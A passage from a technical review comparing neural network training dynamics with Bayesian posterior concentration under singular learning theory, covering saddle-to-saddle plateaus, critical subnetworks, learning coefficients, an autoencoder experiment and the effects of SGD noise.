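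Zhang and colleagues conjecture that units of higher degree compete at least as strongly, and a simulation with cubic units agreed. For a general activation function, the lowest-order term of its Taylor series governs the start of training, provided that the data correlate with that term. (For parity and staircase targets, where gradient learning can be slow for other reasons, a plateau need not indicate a nearby subnetwork.)

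### Why tanh networks miss the saddle

Because tanh is nearly linear around zero, a tanh network with tiny weights initially behaves like a linear one. The incoming weights of all its hidden units turn towards the same direction $r$, so the weight matrix becomes approximately rank 1.

In a linear or ReLU network, this would bring the weights close to a set with an effective width of 1. It does not in a tanh network, because two units with incoming weights $r$ and $2r$ compute $\tanh(r\cdot x)$ and $\tanh(2r\cdot x)$, which are not multiples of each other. At $r\cdot x=1$, the second is 0.96, while twice the first is 1.52. The gradient for the incoming weights also contains the factor $\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)$, which differs between the two units once the weights are no longer small. The gradient then pulls their incoming weights in different directions, so the matrix does not stay at rank 1.

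The saddle with one effective unit still exists, since copying and silencing both work for tanh, but no mechanism leads training towards it. Zhang and colleagues found that their theory could no longer predict the dynamics of a tanh network after the first drop in the loss, and they expect that such networks do not generally have saddle-to-saddle dynamics. With the activation function $z\tanh z$, which is quadratic near zero, training did pause at a saddle with one active unit. Saxe and colleagues' tanh network may have had learning curves like those of a linear network because it stayed mostly in the range where tanh is nearly linear.

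Even though training from small weights bypasses the one-unit function, the posterior can concentrate near it at some sample size if the function fits well enough and has a small enough learning coefficient.

### Which subnetworks are critical, and for how many targets

The constructions above start from a critical point of a narrow network. Shahverdi and colleagues ask more broadly for how many targets a given set of weights contains a critical point. They call the set critically exposed if these targets fill an open region of the space of possible targets, so that a random target has a positive probability of being among them.

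In the quadratic example, the targets are quadratic forms in two variables, which form a three-dimensional space. At weights with one silent unit, the Jacobian of the map from weights to functions has rank 2. The gradient is zero when the error is orthogonal to the Jacobian's two-dimensional image, so each one-unit function is critical for a line of targets. The one-unit functions form a two-dimensional family, so together these lines fill a three-dimensional region. If the Jacobian had rank 3 at these weights, each function would be critical only for the target equal to itself, and these targets would form only a surface.

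Shahverdi and colleagues prove that silent units make weights critically exposed in fully connected networks of any depth with a polynomial activation function that is zero at zero. Under stronger assumptions, they also prove that subnetworks are often singular points of the set of functions. The activation must have more nonzero coefficients than the set of functions has dimensions. After any removals of its own, the layer before the removed units must also be no wider than any earlier layer. The quadratic example does not meet the coefficient condition. Its two units can compute every quadratic form, so the set of functions is a flat space with no singular points, even though the subnetworks are critical.

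In convolutional networks, by contrast, a generic polynomial activation of high degree that is zero at zero gives a Jacobian with full rank at all weights that do not compute the zero function. So no smaller algebraic set of weights that avoids the zero function is critically exposed. Subnetworks can still be singular points of the set of functions, but only where the set crosses itself. Shahverdi and colleagues connect this to experiments in which convolutional networks with almost all weights at zero recovered and learned well.

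This does not contradict the finding that convolutional networks pause at saddles with few kernels. The theorem covers networks with only one kernel per layer, where a subnetwork has a shorter kernel, padded with zeros. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a layer has many kernels, and whole kernels are redundant.

Kohn and colleagues look at the Jacobian itself, without any target. They study fully connected networks with activation $\sigma(z)=z^r$ and prove that the Jacobian loses rank exactly at subnetworks if

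$$r>9\,\bigl(D(D-1)\bigr)^{L-1},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the largest width, not counting the input. If no unit is inactive or redundant and $r$ is large enough, the high powers that different units produce are linearly independent, by a polynomial version of the *abc* conjecture from number theory. The only small changes in the weights that have no first-order effect on the function are then the rescalings of single units, which exist everywhere.

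The required degree is far beyond anything used in practice. It is above 18 for two layers of width at most 2, and above 72,900 for three layers of width 10. The true threshold can be much lower. With two inputs, two hidden units and one output, the same equivalence holds for $r=3$ by direct calculation. It fails for $r=2$, where a unit that takes $x_2$ as its input and has outgoing weight zero is inactive, but the Jacobian still has its full rank of 3. Kohn and colleagues warn that ReLU networks might not have such a clean equivalence either.

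Even where the equivalence holds, a subnetwork need not be a critical point of the loss, because the definition of a subnetwork includes units with only incoming or only outgoing weights. With cubic activations, such a unit lowers the rank from 4 to 3, but its outgoing weight can have a nonzero gradient.

### Fewer units than the target needs

None of these results distinguishes saddles from local minima, and Shahverdi and colleagues leave that question open. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal, 2026) answers it for the set of functions instead of the weights. In a network with one hidden layer and any activation function, a function that needs fewer hidden units than the network has is a local minimum of the distance to the target only if it equals the target.

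This is because a spare unit can take any incoming weights and a tiny outgoing weight of either sign, which adds $\pm t\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the function (or the same with a bias term). These directions span the space in which the distance is measured, so any remaining error correlates with at least one of them, and adding a small multiple of it with the right sign brings the function closer to the target. In the quadratic example, $x_2^2$ is such a direction.

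What this implies about training depends on whether small changes in the weights can produce every nearby function. At the local minimum with outgoing weights 14 and −7, they cannot. Some functions near $7x_1^2$ have lower loss, but no small change in the weights produces them. Ribot and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion about weight space only for critical points where small weight changes can produce every nearby function. Such a point must be a saddle unless its loss is zero, and the point with a silent second unit is one example. Other critical points can be saddles, like the copies with outgoing weights 3.5 and 3.5, or local minima, like those with 14 and −7.

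For deeper networks, they prove the same result when one unit is inactive in every hidden layer and the activations are continuous. When only one layer has an inactive unit, they prove a weaker result, in which targets with a local minimum at a subnetwork can exist but do not fill any open region. This weaker result holds under various conditions, for example if the activations are analytic and that layer's activation is not a polynomial.

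Attention is an exception. In linear attention with one output, several tokens and rank-1 key and query matrices, the function depends on a symmetric matrix with at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. If the target needs two positive eigenvalues, the closest available functions can lie on the edge where the matrix has rank 1. The obstruction is the same as with the outgoing weights 14 and −7, except that here the whole set of functions has an edge. When Ribot and colleagues trained 30 such models on targets of this kind, the second eigenvalue quickly shrank to nearly zero relative to the first. With a softmax, it shrank more slowly.

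Apart from such edges, the shape of the set of functions does not explain why trained networks use fewer units than they have. Ribot and colleagues conclude that any preference for fewer units must have another source, such as the training dynamics or structure in the target. Their result is also compatible with a Bayesian preference, because the posterior depends on how much of weight space produces functions near a given one, and the set of functions alone does not determine this.

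### When half the rank gives the learning coefficient

A lower Jacobian rank suggests a larger volume of good weights, since the function changes to first order in fewer directions. Suppose the true function is the one computed at weights $w_0$, where the Jacobian has rank $k$. Then $k$ independent quantities of the function change to first order, and we can use their changes from $w_0$ as coordinates near $w_0$. The excess loss is at least a constant times the sum of the squares of these coordinates, so $\lambda\ge k/2$.

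The codimension $c$ of the fibre through $w_0$ gives the upper bound $\lambda\le c/2$. If the codimension equals the rank $k$, the loss is quadratic in $k$ directions and flat in all the others, and $\lambda=k/2$. Kohn and colleagues equate the learning coefficient with half the rank in this case. Otherwise, directions in the Jacobian's kernel also contribute, by an amount that depends on higher-order terms.

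In the quadratic example, let the true function be $7x_1^2$ and let the second unit be silent. The rank is 2 and the codimension is 3, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ lies between 1 and 1.5. Two directions are quadratic and contribute $1/2$ each. The remaining error is proportional to $v_2t^2$, where $t$ is the second unit's weight for $x_2$. Its square, $v_2^2t^4$, contributes $1/4$, as in the network that computes $b(ax)^2$, so $\lambda=1.25$. A function that needs both units has rank 3 and $\lambda=1.5$, so the second unit adds $0.25\log n$ to the free energy, about 3.5 at a million data points. Using half the difference in rank instead would give $0.5\log n$, twice the correct increase.

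The same rank can also occur with different coefficients $\lambda$. When the units have degree 10 instead of 2 and the true function is $7x_1^{10}$, the rank at a silent second unit is still 2, but $\lambda$ falls to 1.1 because the remaining error is flatter.

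## Training and posterior sampling compared in experiments

For most nonlinear networks, nobody can calculate the order in which features appear, either during training or in the posterior. The alternative is to train a network, sample its posterior, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this for a network with 18 weights, small enough for a sampler to explore its posterior at moderate sample sizes.

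### Six features in a plane

The network is an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after compressing it, in this case from six numbers to two. It computes

$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where $W$ is a 2×6 matrix and $b$ contains six biases. Column $W_i$ is a point in the plane that represents feature $i$. Only one feature is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. When feature $j$ has the value $x_j$, output $i$ is $W_i\cdot W_j\,x_j+b_i$, or zero if that is negative. Features less than 90° apart therefore interfere with each other, and a negative bias can suppress the interference.

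Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the expected loss. In the 4-gon, four columns of length 1 point in perpendicular or opposite directions. The network reproduces the four corresponding features perfectly and outputs zero for the other two. In the 6-gon, neighbouring columns are 60° apart. A feature with value 1 adds 0.87 to each neighbouring output, and a bias of −0.62 removes all but 0.25 of it. The polygons with fewer corners play a similar role to subnetworks because some features are missing, but they are not subnetworks in the earlier sense because both hidden units are in use.

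| Critical point | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon with a constant sixth output | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each coefficient is half the number of directions in which the loss is quadratic. Near the 6-gon, only rotating all the columns together leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is quadratic in the other 17 directions, so $\lambda=17/2$. At the 5-gon, the sixth column and its bias can also move without affecting the loss, as long as the column stays short and the bias stays negative. These three weights are therefore free, which leaves 14 quadratic directions and gives $\lambda=14/2$. In the variant in the second row, the sixth column is zero and its bias is exactly 1/12, so these three weights are not free.

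### The posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon

Chen and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain method that gives the weights random momentum and follows their motion across the posterior. The prior was a standard Gaussian. For each sample size, they generated ten data sets, ran six chains on each from random starting points, and kept 3,000 samples per data set. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the polygon around its columns and the number of positive biases. They also grouped similar samples and inspected examples to check that the samples were close to the known critical points.

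The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 data points. To predict this, they set the two free energies equal:

$$0.02055\,n=1.5\log n+2.75 .$$

The left side is the 6-gon's advantage in fit. The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, which has lower density at the 6-gon because the 6-gon's weights are larger. The solution is $n=601$. Without the constant, the solution would be about 445, so the close match depends on a term that the leading-order theory omits.

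The losses in the prediction also omit, without explanation, the factor of 1/2 that the paper's probability model puts in front of the squared error. Including it would move the predicted transition to about 1,300. The prediction near 600 therefore matches the experiment only if the sampler also left the factor out, or if other neglected constants compensate for it.

The method worked only for a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 data points, the posterior was so spread out that many samples resembled no known critical point. At 4,000, it was so concentrated that most chains began near the 5-gon with a constant output and rarely left. Only one of them reached the 6-gon. In a second test, with five features, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as predicted.

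### Training the same network

Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 data points with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. One set of runs started at a 4-gon with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Another set of 400 runs started at samples from the posterior for 100 data points. In both sets, the loss plateaued at the levels of the known critical points.

They recorded four sequences of transitions. The critical points differ in how many features the network reproduces, because a large negative bias can switch off some outputs of a 4-gon. The table gives the number of features reproduced at each plateau, the loss from their formula, and the coefficients they estimated separately at each critical point.

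| Features reproduced | Loss | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 | 1.9, 2.1, 3.0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.271, 0.222 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 | 2.6, 3.4, 5.3 |
| 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069, 0.062 | 4.1, 5.8, 7.7, 9.9 |

At every transition, the loss fell and the estimated coefficient rose. Chen and colleagues also estimated the coefficient during training, every 30 passes through the data. These estimates jumped at each transition too, although they were negative at some of the high-loss plateaus.

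The estimates are not precise enough to settle every case. In the second row, the coefficient rises by less than 0.1, while the standard deviation of each estimate is close to 0.9. Chen and colleagues could not determine whether a Bayesian antecedent exists for this transition or for the first one in the top row. With their constants, both antecedents would occur at fewer than 25 data points, where the free energy formula is unreliable. They judged that the other six transitions have antecedents.

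In the longest sequence, the antecedents exist but the posterior does not follow the same path as training. With the same constants, the three antecedents come at roughly 190, 380 and 1,600 data points, in the same order as the training steps. But the 6-gon starts to dominate the posterior at about 600 data points. The last point of the sequence, the 5-gon with a constant output, never dominates the posterior because the 6-gon has the same coefficient and a lower loss.

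Training on 1,000 data points never made the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the sampled posterior was mostly at the 6-gon for that amount of data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may occur with a low probability per step. A more specific reason is that, because of the ReLU function, the sixth output is zero for every input and the sixth feature has no effect on the other outputs if the sixth column is short enough and its bias negative enough. The gradient with respect to the column's two weights and the bias is then exactly zero on every data point, so neither the average gradient nor the noise from small batches can move them. The posterior sampler can still move them because its momentum is random. Training runs that went from the 5-gon to its constant-output variant must have started near the edge of this flat region.

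### What the starting weights leave open

Chen and colleagues started training near 4-gons so that it would pass through high-loss critical points early, making transitions easier to observe. Even so, only seven of 30 random seeds produced a transition. They show all seven of these runs in addition to their main example.

The experiment therefore shows that training can move between these critical points, but not that it would find them from small random weights. The first plateau resulted largely from where the runs began. Starting at posterior samples has a similar drawback. Those weights already lie where the posterior is concentrated, so the choice of starting point accounts for some of the agreement between the plateaus and the Bayesian regions.

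All six features also have the same distribution, so no feature is stronger than another, and the experiment can only compare how many features the network represents. In linear networks, the two orders differed when features varied in both input variance and coefficient, but this experiment does not test a comparable case.

### Later tests in other networks

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, compared posterior sampling with training in a network with a single attention layer. Its task was to output, at each position in a sequence, the token from the previous position. They averaged over the other weights to obtain a posterior for the attention pattern $G$, which they approximated by

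$$G=c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}.$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf 1$ is the matrix of ones, which attends to all tokens equally, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The two coefficients measure how strongly the network uses each pattern.

With softmax attention, the posterior jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, when two separate minima of the free energy become equally deep. With linear attention, uniform attention grows continuously from zero at a small sample size, and copying gradually replaces it as the data set grows. Lavie and colleagues found the predicted transition both in posterior samples and in networks trained with Adam.

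This directly tests whether trained networks end up where the posterior does, but it compares separate networks trained on data sets of different sizes, so it does not show the order of learning within a single run. For that order, Lavie and colleagues point to earlier work on two-layer transformers, which first ignored the context, then used the overall frequencies of its tokens, and finally used which token followed which. Those stages resemble the sequence of no attention, uniform attention and copying in their theory. The resemblance supports a shared order in this case, across two different architectures.

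Other recent work tests the theory's predictions during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the procedure, which is to model the optimiser's path as an idealised Bayesian learning process, derive predictions from singular learning theory, and test them in networks trained in the usual way. The paper itself predicts that a training example's influence on the network changes during training and peaks at transitions.

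Elliott and colleagues applied this approach to an agent that learned to reach a goal on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the goal was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the goal where possible, and finally learned to go straight to the goal. At each transition, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply, and the estimated learning coefficient rose.

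A rising coefficient fits the Bayesian account, but it is weak evidence that training and the posterior adopt features in the same order. In the linear network with unequal input variances, every training step lowered the loss and raised the coefficient, yet the posterior adopted the features in the opposite order. The coefficient can also fall in transformers where a structure forms and later dissolves.

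### Could gradient noise sample the posterior?

If the noise in training made the weights wander through the posterior, agreement between the two would be no surprise. There is a form of noise that does this. In Langevin dynamics, the weights follow the gradient and also receive random pushes of equal strength in every direction:

$$dw=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{2/n}\;dB .$$

If this process runs long enough, the probability density of the weights settles to the posterior for $n$ data points and a flat prior, which is proportional to $e^{-nL}$.

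Even perfect sampling of this kind would not be enough to reproduce the Bayesian order, because the process settles to the posterior for one value of $n$, while the Bayesian order compares posteriors at different values. Training would have to settle at each effective sample size before moving to a larger one. The plateaus of saddle-to-saddle training instead come from the slow growth of tiny weights, and they occur even without noise.

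Batch noise also differs from Langevin noise in its structure. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* calculates the covariance of batch noise for Gaussian whitened inputs and a fresh batch at every step. The covariance has two parts. One comes from the difference between the network's matrix and the target, and vanishes when the two are equal. The other comes from random errors in the labels. Both parts vanish at the origin, because each layer's gradient on every data point contains the other layers' weights as factors.

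To follow single features, the paper makes two assumptions. Alignment means that the network's matrix has no components that mix one target feature's input with another's output. Balance means that $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}=W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ for neighbouring layers, the condition under which the conserved difference of gradient flow is zero. For two layers, the strength $w$ of a feature with final strength $s$ then fluctuates at the rate

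$$D(w)=\frac{4\eta}{b}\,\bigl(2(s-w)^2+\sigma^2\bigr)\,w^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ the batch size and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the label noise. Without label noise, the fluctuations peak when the feature is half learned. With four layers, they peak at 60% of its final strength. The noise is thus largest during transitions and very small on the plateaus between them.

In experiments with target strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, networks trained on one data point at a time learned the features from strongest to weakest, as they do under gradient descent, but more slowly. A simulation of the continuous noise model reproduced this order but missed much of the delay. In one comparison, actual training took about 200 units of time to learn all the features, while the simulation took 30.

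The two assumptions held only approximately. Most of the mixed components stayed small during training, but a few rose temporarily while the network learned a feature. When training started from ordinary random weights, the layers became more balanced relative to their size, mainly because the weights grew. They never became as balanced as in runs that started exactly balanced. The predicted size of the fluctuations was still close to the measured size.

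### Where the noise settles

After all the features have been learned, the result depends on the label noise. The paper finds that without label noise, the distribution of each feature's strength collapses to a single point, $w=s$, which is also where gradient flow ends. The posterior for a finite data set is spread out, so training without label noise does not sample it.

With label noise, the distribution is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, the form that Langevin dynamics would give. For two layers, its variance is about $\eta\sigma^2s/b$, if the learning rate is small. The posterior variance in ordinary linear regression with whitened inputs is about $\sigma^2/n$, which does not depend on $s$. The two are equal when

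$$n=\frac{b}{\eta s}.$$

With $\eta=0.005$ and a batch size of 1, this gives 200 data points for a feature of strength 1 and 500 for one of strength 0.4. Because these numbers differ, even here training does not reproduce the posterior for any single sample size. The authors also suspect that the distribution would eventually collapse to a point.

Simulations of the continuous model without label noise ended with a wider spread than the theory predicted, while actual training concentrated at $w=s$ as expected. Smaller simulation steps reduced the spread, which the paper treats as weak evidence that the discrepancy comes from numerical error.

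### Attraction to simpler networks

Noise can nevertheless affect which features a network learns. Return to the two-weight network, now trained on single data points with Gaussian inputs. Near the origin, each random push is proportional to the weights themselves, so the noise multiplies them by random factors. Random factors that average to 1 still make a typical path shrink: a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves 99% of the original. In the continuous model, the weights of a feature of strength $s$ typically grow at the rate

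$$s-\frac{\eta}{b}\Bigl(s^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Bigr)$$

instead of $s$. For $\eta/b=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, features of strength 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 grow at rates of about 0.33, 0.15 and 0.05. The order is the same, but the weaker features lose more of their speed. At a strength of 0.05, the rate is slightly negative, and the feature never appears. With several inputs, noise from one input also feeds the weights of the others, which can offset or outweigh this effect, so the calculation shows a mechanism and not a general law.

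The same mechanism can pull weights towards other invariant sets, such as those where hidden units are silent or identical. These units stay silent or identical on every batch, so noise vanishes in the directions that lead out of the set. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) found evidence of this attraction in trained deep networks, where stochastic gradient descent often moved towards subnetworks with vanishing or redundant units. It connected this to the observation that long early training at a large learning rate helps networks generalize.

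This preference for simple networks resembles the one in Bayesian inference, but it depends on the learning rate and batch size, not on the volume of good weights. It is also one-sided. According to the literature review in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Wang and Jacot found that in deep linear networks with a penalty on large weights, batch noise can cause jumps from high to low rank but not back. Langevin noise can cause jumps in both directions, as posterior sampling requires.

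Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The same review cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which convolutional networks and transformers trained first with high noise and then with low noise reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

### Slow movement along flat directions

Noise can also keep training away from the simplest solutions. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies one- and two-dimensional losses for models that are linear in the input but not in the weights. For these models, the noise covariance near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian. The noise therefore vanishes to leading order in directions where the loss is flatter than quadratic.

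In one experiment, the loss was lowest along a line, and the flattest point on the line was the origin. When the loss was quadratic across the line, noise pushed the weights off it and the gradient then moved them slightly towards the origin. Repeating this brought the weights to the origin, where the posterior also concentrates. In another experiment, all along the line, the loss was flatter than quadratic in every direction. Training stopped wherever it first came close to the line, although no barrier separated that point from the origin, where the posterior still concentrated.

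The one-dimensional results were similar. Training escaped from a quadratic minimum over a barrier to a flatter minimum if the learning rate was large enough. When both minima were flatter than quadratic, no run escaped during the simulations, even though the posterior favoured the flatter of the two. Extra degeneracy lowers a region's free energy but can also make the region harder for training to reach.

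Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, build this restricted movement into a theory of the late stages of training. They treat the weights as particles diffusing through a porous material, in which the local learning coefficient determines how much room there is. In their experiments, the distance travelled by the weights grew more slowly late in training than it would in ordinary diffusion, as the comparison suggests. In a region where the rate of diffusion $D$ is roughly constant, and with their friction constant set to 1, they derive a steady state with density proportional to

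$$e^{-L/D}.$$

With a flat prior, this has the form of a posterior for $1/D$ data points. They describe it as a tempered posterior that accounts for which weights training can reach.

The result requires large batches and late training, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker state it for a local steady state "if it exists". In their model, $D$ depends on the learning coefficient, so regions with different coefficients correspond to different sample sizes, and a single free energy comparison cannot rank them all. The derivation also needs the coefficient to be nearly constant within a region, which they expect away from phase transitions. The result can therefore describe how training spreads around one solution, but not the order in which it moves from one plateau to the next.
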